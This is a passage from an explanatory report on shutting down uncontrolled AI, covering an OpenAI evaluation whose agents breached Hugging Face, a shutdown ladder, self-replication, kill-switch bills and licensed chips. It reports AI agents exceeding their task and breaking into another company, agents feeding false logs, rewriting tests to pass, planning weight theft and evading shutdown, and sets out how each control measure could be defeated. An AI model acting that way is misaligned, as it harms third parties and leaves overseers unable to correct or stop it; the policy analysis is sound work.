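| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after a short interruption |
| About 9 to 13 July | The agents carried out the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident |
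| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own agents to the Hugging Face incident |
| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI found one more version from that family and shut it down |

OpenAI could have stopped the runs at any point. It interrupted its cybersecurity evaluations in early July, then restarted them two days before the intrusion began. The failures came at the early steps. Somebody noticed a problem in May, but OpenAI says the significance of such signs wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the evaluation and let it continue. OpenAI decided to stop 22 days later, after the intrusion had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the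 company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

The later steps took time too. Ten days passed between the first stops and the shutdown of the last version that OpenAI found, even though the models were running on computers that OpenAI controlled and nobody needed a court order or another country's permission.

Warnings are easier to interpret afterwards, and a company that stopped work at every alert would get little done. But this case was in some ways easy, because OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the software that graded their work. An AI that was trying to hide from people would presumably have been harder to catch.

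When one of its most severe alerts goes off, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because nobody had concluded that it had to stop. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would give staff ample time if they acted within half an hour, but would be almost useless if they took three weeks.

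Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, says in the *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a kill switch depends on companies deciding in advance how they will respond, and that those without the right policies "have no prayer". OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no human involved. That would remove the delay of waiting for a person to act, but an attacker who could set off false alarms could then switch off the company's systems.

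### Deciding who is responsible

Loss of control would be harder to recognise for a government facing an attack from an unknown source than for OpenAI, which knew whose agents it was investigating. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times in 2025. Participants played senior officials advising the US president after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

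Until then, the participants couldn't agree on a response because it depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against a country while asking for its cooperation, so a wrong guess could make the shutdown much harder.

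The participants did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. This suggests a way round the second step. A government can disconnect the machines an attack is coming from without knowing whether the attacker is human, but it does have to know which machines those are.

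Participants wanted to shut down the riskiest systems without shutting down everything, but doubted that the government could. They had no list of what to unplug first and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also didn't know how much harm their emergency measures would do to the public.

During the exercise, people with relevant experience kept asking for plans and tools that they didn't think existed, which is evidence that these are missing. The exercise can't show how likely a real shutdown would be to fail, because its designers wrote a hard scenario, each session lasted two hours, and only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials.

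*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) finds it unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Several proposed laws try to settle these questions, but an official facing the problem today would have to rely on existing powers.

### Six rungs, from monitoring to the power grid

A study from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab examines those powers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges possible responses to an uncontrolled AI as a ladder. The higher rungs cost more and do more damage to bystanders, so people would normally try the lower ones first.

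| Rung | Action | Who would do it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI | The developer or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords and accounts | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
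| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the data centre | Internet carriers and exchanges | Officials have to reach many companies, and a single missed connection is a problem |
| 6 | Cut off electricity from the grid | The power company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

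How much protection several rungs provide depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of rungs 2 to 5 had a 70% chance of stopping the AI. If they failed independently, all four would fail less than 1% of the time (0.3 to the fourth power). But if whatever defeated one of them always defeated the rest, all four would fail 30% of the time. Rungs 2 to 6 all depend on rung 1, because nobody will try them unless someone detects the AI.

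Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why people might have to cut an AI's power through the grid: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the AI may have turned the developer's passwords and monitoring against the developer, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI could cause all four by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge, or by feeding them false data. They argue that all four happening at once would therefore be "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange" rather than remarkable bad luck.

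This argument is sound for an AI that understands its situation well and wants to avoid shutdown. It applies less to the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which were trying to complete an evaluation. People missed those warnings without any AI causing them to.

Their main example lies between these cases. A medium-sized company licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so rung 3 fails. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates so many accounts that nobody has a full list, so rung 2 fails. It demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the company false activity logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong.

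None of the steps in this story is far-fetched, but all of them have to happen. In particular, the data centre's operator could still stop the agent by switching off the rented machines, and would probably want to if the police called. Power from the grid matters only if the operator refuses, can't be reached or no longer controls the building.

### Cutting the power

The most drastic option is Turing's idea of turning off the power at strategic moments. If an AI in the United States escaped its owner's control and had to be stopped this way, Colgan and colleagues write, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law." They consider the courts the most realistic route if companies won't act voluntarily, and cutting power through the grid "at best a weak backstop".

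Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that power grid rules make no provision for urgently cutting power to an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the AI could have copied itself.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. These include trouble finding where the agent is running, backup power at the data centre, and uncertainty about the law and about which institutions should act. They accept that a government facing the end of civilisation might quickly set such legal obstacles aside. They are concerned with a moderately dangerous AI on identifiable hardware, where the threat is serious but officials would still expect to follow the law.

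Cutting off grid power may not shut down a data centre, because data centres are built to survive a power cut. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. In the summer of 2025, a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres. The data centres that the substation served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

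The US government has an emergency power to take data centres off the grid, but it would be little use against a rogue AI. During heat waves in 2026, the Energy Department allowed grid operators to tell large customers to switch to their own generators (Spotlight PA, 2026). Switching frees grid electricity for everyone else while the computers keep running. To stop an AI, somebody would also have to turn off the generators or wait for them to run out of fuel.

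The delay would matter less if the AI couldn't move to other computers. Suppose a court order takes three days and the generators last another two. Cutting the power would still work against an agent that needed two weeks to find other computers, but not against one that needed a day. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly restart elsewhere, and acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work against the rest. That is a large exception, because people would try to cut an AI's power only if it was already hard to stop in other ways.

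### Copies in many places

How quickly an AI could restart elsewhere depends partly on what it needs to run. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a dangerous model are "more numerous, smaller and less visible" than those that could have trained it, as Colgan and colleagues put it.

The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so this example assumes a model whose weights consist of a trillion numbers. At one byte per number, the weights take up a terabyte. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, so two of these servers could hold the weights with room to spare. They would use about 20 kilowatts, which is 0.02% of the supply to a 100-megawatt data centre and would be hard to notice on its electricity bill. The model is too large for an ordinary laptop, but it could run in a small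 company's server room.

Sending the file would take about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Companies can make this much harder by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than nine days, which would give security staff time to notice it.

Some agents can move without copying the model's weights. Colgan and colleagues write that some seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. This may be less alarming if the agent is only a small program that sends requests to a model in a data centre. The program could run on a phone, but it would stop working if the company running the model cut off its account. The hardest copies to stop are those that have both the weights and the hardware to run them, because they no longer depend on the developer.

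Researchers usually test whether a model could copy itself by splitting the job into steps, such as obtaining the weights, paying for servers, installing a working copy and keeping it running unnoticed. Models can do many of these steps in simplified settings. That doesn't show that a model could do all of them in a row against real defences, because the AI, too, needs every step to go right. With an 80% chance of success at each of four steps, it would complete all four about 41% of the time. But an AI can also make many attempts. If each had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 63% of the time.

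Once copies of the AI exist in many places, people have to stop all of them. The table shows their chance of succeeding if they are equally likely to find and stop each copy.

| Number of separate copies | All stopped, at 99% per copy | All stopped, at 99.9% per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 37% |

A shutdown that missed one copy in 1,000 would still work well if the surviving copy could do little harm and couldn't spread. But if the number of copies doubled every week, one survivor would become about 1,000 in ten weeks. A shutdown therefore needs a separate step to keep the system off. OpenAI moved the weights of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident into restricted storage, so that nobody could easily start them again. No company can do this for a model whose weights anyone can download.

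Hardware limits help people trying to shut down an AI. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that even a superintelligence would remain bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. It would still need physical machines, which limits where it could hide, but people might not know which machines it was using.

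### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three options the United States could use by itself, at short notice, against a catastrophic AI that had spread around the world. He assumes that such an AI could survive without human maintainers, which no AI can do today.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse has a field of about 50,000 volts per metre. A conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the field tenfold, leaving 50 volts. Data centres may have this kind of protection because of how they are built, and the only way to find out how well it would work is to set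 off a pulse.

Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses could wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for using this option could ever be met, and that doubt seems reasonable.

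The second option is to shut down the internet so that the AI's copies can't spread or coordinate. He considers three ways to do this.

| Target | What people would have to do | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The routes between networks | Make nearly all the largest network operators withdraw their routes at the same time | Set up new routes through smaller networks |
| The system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Shut down all 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run | Use the numerical addresses directly |
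| Physical connections | Disconnect the main internet exchanges and undersea cables | Use satellites, private cables and other exchanges |

The root servers may be the easiest target, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep their own copies of the addresses, so most domain names would keep working for about a day. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables.

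None of these methods would remove the AI from computers it was already using. People would have to find it without the internet, while hospitals, banks, emergency services and factories struggled with the same loss of communications. An internet shutdown could contain the AI and give people time, but they would need a good plan for using that time.

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. This resembles the fifth survival story that Dung suggested, in which aligned AIs hold the others in check.

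A hunter/killer AI might have an advantage, since its owners could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI had to steal processing power. But to compete, it might need as much independence as its target, which would make it hard for people to control. If they restricted it to keep it safe, it might lose. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative.

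He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't reliably stop an AI that had spread worldwide, and that preventing such a spread is therefore extremely important. His paper is strong evidence against relying only on a last-minute global shutdown. It is weaker evidence against shutdowns in general, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and assumed there was no time to organise help from other countries. He notes that more options would be available if governments and companies agreed beforehand on who would disconnect what.

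### When stopping costs more than waiting

Vermeer is much more optimistic about stopping an AI at a known location. He told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable", and that local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Shutting them down therefore takes more work, but this isn't a serious objection while one company controls all the computers. The Hugging Face incident supports Vermeer, since OpenAI could stop the runs once it chose to.

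He doubts whether people would choose to shut a system down. Even where a kill switch is easy to build, he told Hall, the incentives are "just not aligned" to use it, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares, both critics of the AI companies, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off their sources of revenue and have found reasons to dismiss one warning after another. When tests showed AIs planning to steal their own weights, for example, the companies could say that the AI was too incompetent to succeed.

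OpenAI's behaviour after the incident is some evidence against this. The company paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, at what it described as significant cost. But it did this after a public embarrassment, and the models involved were research models or models under evaluation, which would be easier to withdraw than a product used by millions of people.

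A simple calculation shows why. Suppose stopping an AI costs *C*, letting a dangerous one continue would cause harm *H*, and the chance that it really is dangerous is *p*. If stopping it would prevent all the harm, stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

| Situation | Cost of stopping | Harm the decision-maker counts | Stop if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people depend on the AI | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% |
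| Hospitals and utilities depend on it | $200 million | $1 billion | 20% |
| Few depend on it, but its owner would bear only a tenth of the harm | $10 million | $100 million | 10% |
| Many depend on it, and its owner would bear only a tenth of the harm | $200 million | $100 million | Never |

In the last case, the owner would lose more by stopping the AI than by letting the disaster happen, even if it were certain that the AI was dangerous. The owner might still stop it out of conscience or fear of prosecution, but would have a financial incentive to keep it running. Making the owner pay for all the harm would bring the threshold back down to 20%.

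That is still high for an emergency in which nobody has all the facts. If a hospital used an AI to schedule operations and check prescriptions, switching it off without warning could harm patients within hours. A power company that used the same model to balance supply and demand might have blackouts. Officials would have to weigh definite, immediate harm against a danger that might not be real, and some would reasonably want to wait for more evidence.

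Swoboda and colleagues expect that a superintelligence might embed itself in power grids and banking to make a shutdown too disruptive. This dependence could also develop without the AI planning it. Hospitals and power companies would become dependent on an AI by buying a product that worked well and getting rid of whatever they had used before. An aligned AI and a misaligned one would look equally useful to them, so a shutdown could grow more disruptive for years before anyone had a reason to attempt one.

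People can reduce that cost in advance. A company could keep an older model ready to take over from a newer one, though this would help only if the older model didn't have the same fault. Hospitals could keep staff who know how to work without AI, and have them practise it. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and manual controls for the machines that AI might compromise. In the example above, if backups reduced the cost of stopping from $200 million to $20 million, officials who counted all the harm could justify a shutdown at a 2% chance of danger instead of 20%.

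## What would kill-switch laws and built-in off switches change?

Backups make a shutdown less disruptive, but somebody still needs the authority to order it and the technical means to carry it out. In 2026, politicians in the United States and Britain proposed laws to provide both. Engineers have also suggested building an off switch into AI chips.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It would cover a company that meets three conditions:

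- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices.
- It offers that system to others, for example as a hosted service.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as gentler measures such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version.

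The government could order a company to act after any of these incidents:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down.
- The AI does something its developer or operator didn't intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million of damage.
- The AI hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The AI pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

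*AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes loss of control under the bill as a risky action that the developer didn't intend, but the bill's text doesn't require any risk. If a programmer asked an agent to fix a bug and it rewrote the tests so that the faulty program passed, officials could argue that this was a loss of control. They would struggle to justify a full shutdown, though, because the order has to be proportionate to the incident.

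The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, not on a warning alone. But loss of control counts as an incident with no minimum level of harm, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt.

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable | The company preserves the model's weights and records, tells users about the order and confirms that it has complied |
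| 48 hours after the order | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider, while the order stays in force |
| Five days after that request | The Secretary decides, and silence counts as a refusal |
| 60 days after the order | Last chance to ask a federal appeals court to review it |

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. A year of defiance could therefore cost up to $7.3 billion. A company that made more than that from the system in that year would lose less by paying the fine than by switching the system off, though the government could also ask a court to force it to comply.

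The bill is lenient about switches that don't work. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that found out during an emergency that its kill switch was broken could apparently take four weeks to repair it without penalty. The bill also doesn't expressly require companies to test the switch beforehand.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it. Its chances might then improve, because Democrats will control both houses and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House. But President Trump said before the midterms that he would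 become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, as Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

In September, Republican senator John Kennedy tried to pass a similar bill, his AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. His fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it, according to Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul warned that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*.

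### Which systems an order could reach

The bill works best for a commercial model that runs on computers its developer controls. The developer can already shut down such a model, so the bill would mainly add a clear procedure for forcing the developer to do so. The government has acted without one before. In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors say that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities.

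The bill probably doesn't address that problem, although its sponsors say it does. A model that is very good at hacking and does what its users ask isn't out of control, and the bill doesn't allow an order based on dangerous abilities alone.

The bill covers only models that a company offers to others, so it leaves out models the company uses only internally. This is a serious gap because the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and a model working inside a company may have access to the company's code, its computers and the weights of other models.

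The bill would also do little about a copy on someone else's hardware. If thieves stole a model's weights and ran them on rented servers, the developer could shut down its own copies but not theirs. The thieves would be unlikely to earn the $500 million needed for the bill to cover them, or to obey the order. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out that switches are harder to use on local machines, partly because the user may tamper with the device. The company in the Brown University study's example, which adapts a licensed model for hacking, would probably also earn too little to be covered.

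Homeland Security could narrow some of these gaps. The bill requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, taking into account how developers make weights available. But it gives the department no such power over the definition of an incident, which excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

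That exclusion might have kept the bill from covering the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, even though the sponsors cite the breach as a reason for the bill. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside an OpenAI evaluation that used an unreleased model. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents left that environment when they broke into another company. That reading is reasonable, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the government would still have to show that the model was a covered one.

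Even if the bill had applied, an order would probably have come too late. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last version it found. If the 15 days had started with the alert on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, near the end of the intrusion. Congress could fix much of this by covering models that companies use internally, limiting the exclusion to tests that stay inside their controlled environment, and requiring urgent reports within a day.

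### Britain, the EU and California

British proposals target data centres rather than companies. Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow regulations that give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an emergency. According to Computer Weekly, the risks behind the proposal include autonomous cyberattacks and a superintelligent AI escaping human oversight. Such an order could stop an unreleased model or a stolen copy running in a British data centre, which the American bill would not cover.

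In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). Members of the House of Lords have also called for emergency powers. The government rejected the idea in September 2026, and the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The government also refused to back Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligence, although it was reportedly exploring narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

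In December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against a British AI law, saying it could cut the country off from the newest models. He said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*).

The Cabinet Office is right that Britain can't switch off a model running in Virginia, but Britain could still use the power to stop one running in Slough. Reynolds's worry applies more convincingly to a broad law that puts duties on developers than to an emergency power, though companies might hesitate to build data centres that ministers could close. Another objection, in Kelly (2026), *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, is that British firms would still depend on foreign technology. A British switch would not protect them if another government switched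 off a model they relied on.

The EU's AI Act, which is already law, requires a stop button with a narrower purpose. Under Article 14, the person overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. If an employer used this button, its own screening system would stop, but every other copy of the underlying model would keep running. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

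The Act's rules for general-purpose models come closer to a kill switch. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, equal to 30 days of the maximum American penalty. But withdrawing a product from the market is slower than an emergency stop, and the Act mostly exempts research and testing before release.

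California nearly adopted a broader requirement in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed a way to stop the training and every copy under its control, whether or not it had released the model. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off their customers' models. The bill would have covered internal models and some copies on other people's hardware, both of which the 2026 bill in Congress leaves out.

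Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement but makes large developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk.

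### Chips that need permission to run

All these laws depend on somebody obeying an order. Manufacturers could instead make chips that stop automatically unless they keep receiving permission to run. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described one version in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Each AI chip would contain a secure component that checked for a valid licence. The regulator or manufacturer would sign licences with a secret digital key so nobody else could forge them. When a licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until it received a new one. CNAS was mainly interested in enforcing export controls, but the same mechanism could stop an AI.

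Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a faster version to Hall. The authorities would send each data-centre chip a message every minute, and the chip would stop working if the message didn't arrive.

Whether a licence lasts a minute or a month matters a great deal. The table is based on the assumptions that chips renew each licence only when it expires and that renewal dates are spread evenly.

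| How long a licence lasts | Average wait before a chip stops, once renewals end | Share of chips that a one-day failure of the licensing service would stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 100% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 100% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 14% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 3% |

A short licence stops a dangerous AI quickly, but everyone then depends on a service that must never fail. If even one message in a million went missing, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose a chip about six times an hour. Letting chips miss a few messages in a row would prevent these losses, but it wouldn't protect against a failure of the whole service.

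The main advantage of these chips is that an AI couldn't escape just by copying itself to another data centre, since the chips there would need licences too. If the authorities were willing to stop all the chips, they wouldn't have to find every copy. If they wanted to stop only the dangerous system, they would still need to know which chips it was using, because each licence applies to a chip, not a model.

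The scheme would miss chips already in use and chips from manufacturers that refused to take part. Owners with enough time and equipment might remove or bypass the secure component. Anyone with the signing key could keep any chip running, so an AI that obtained the key could license its own hardware.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, strongly opposes hardware kill switches. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that one would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and that gave officials a way to listen in. In 1994, the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could get around this access.

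Nvidia has a commercial interest in this, since foreign customers may not buy chips that Washington can switch off, but the security objection is still sound. Anyone who stole the key could threaten to stop every licensed chip in the world at once, which no criminal can do today. Splitting the key among several organisations would reduce that danger but make it harder to renew licences every minute. Longer licences that several organisations approve therefore look more practical than Nitzberg's version, although they would stop chips too slowly for many emergencies.

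### Pausing unless the alarm is false

Companies can change their own rules without waiting for new chips or laws. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff pause an activity unless they can show that a severe alert is false. The rule also covers internal tests, which the American bill mostly leaves out.

Suppose a company gets 200 such alerts a year, two of them real, and its staff can rule out 90% of the false ones in time. They will pause about 20 harmless activities and the two dangerous ones, so about one pause in eleven (9%) will stop a dangerous activity. Those pauses are worthwhile if the threshold for stopping is a 1% chance of danger, as in the earlier example of an AI that few people depend on, but not if hospitals rely on the AI and the threshold is 20%.

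The rule could fail if staff dismissed alerts as false too quickly. On 27 June, they traced the alert to a known evaluation. If they had treated that as proof of a false alarm, the new rule would have changed nothing. The rule also depends on the monitoring system raising an alert, and OpenAI can drop the rule at any time.

### A switch for AI development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, uses "off switch" in a much wider sense. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, defines it as the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development and deployment around the world. Governments could build this capacity before agreeing whether to use it. They would need to be able to locate advanced chips, check what people use them for, and halt that use.

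MIRI researchers later drafted an international agreement that would put this into practice. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed, and would require governments to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of that speed would take about five years to reach the training limit.

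This makes secret training difficult, but running an existing model takes far less computing power. The two servers in the earlier example could hold a model with a trillion numbers, and together they contain 16 H200 chips. These are about as fast as H100s, so the pair would be right at the limit and might escape monitoring. The agreement would therefore be much better at preventing the creation of a new dangerous model than at stopping copies of one that had already leaked.

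Better training methods would also weaken the limit. If the computing power needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, then after about two years developers could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes 10²⁵ today. The draft would therefore restrict some AI research, but this restriction would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

Under MIRI's approach, people would act before there was a superintelligence to resist them, which is a large advantage over an emergency shutdown. The difficulty is political, because the United States and China would both have to accept inspections and give up a technology that each hopes to lead in. Governments have agreed to inspections of nuclear material, but chips are much more widespread and have many more peaceful uses.

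### The case against mandatory switches

Governments could abuse the power to switch off AI. The American bill would require the Secretary to identify an incident and report to Congress, so *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) exaggerates when it warns that the government could order a shutdown "on a whim". But the bill defines loss of control loosely enough to fit many ordinary failures, and a company would first have to appeal to the official who gave the order. A government with a grudge could keep a company's main product offline until a court stepped in. Requiring a judge's approval for any shutdown longer than a few days would reduce this risk without delaying the initial response.

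A mandatory switch also gives attackers a new target. They could steal an administrator's password, forge a shutdown order or fake the signs of a rogue AI. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in response to most fake shutdown requests. Signed orders would help, as they did in those tests, but only if the signing keys stayed secret.

False alarms and disruption become more serious as more people depend on a system. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns about how businesses would keep operating if the government shut down a model they used. The bill calls for companies to warn users where practicable, and lets Homeland Security require companies to have a backup or earlier version ready. The backup provision may be one of the bill's most useful, because it makes officials less reluctant to use the switch.

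Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks policymakers should focus on mandatory monitoring instead. According to Giella, Gates said that AIs can't yet "autonomously grab computers" and become impossible to shut down, and that the debate shows how nontechnical some people are. The Hugging Face incident partly supports him, since OpenAI had the means to stop its agents but misread the warnings. A second bill in Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is closer to his view. It would have the US standards agency, NIST, develop standards for tracking agents, verifying who built them and revoking their access. But monitoring is of little use if companies can't stop a misbehaving AI, and they can't install an off switch after losing control of it.

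Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the Kill Switch Act, expects the bill to speed up American AI. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says in the Lieu office's press release, meaning that customers will trust companies that can control their products. This is plausible for hosted models, whose developers already have most of what the bill requires. Complying would be much harder for companies that publish their models' weights, because they can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. A law requiring them to be able to stop every copy would in effect ban them from publishing the weights.
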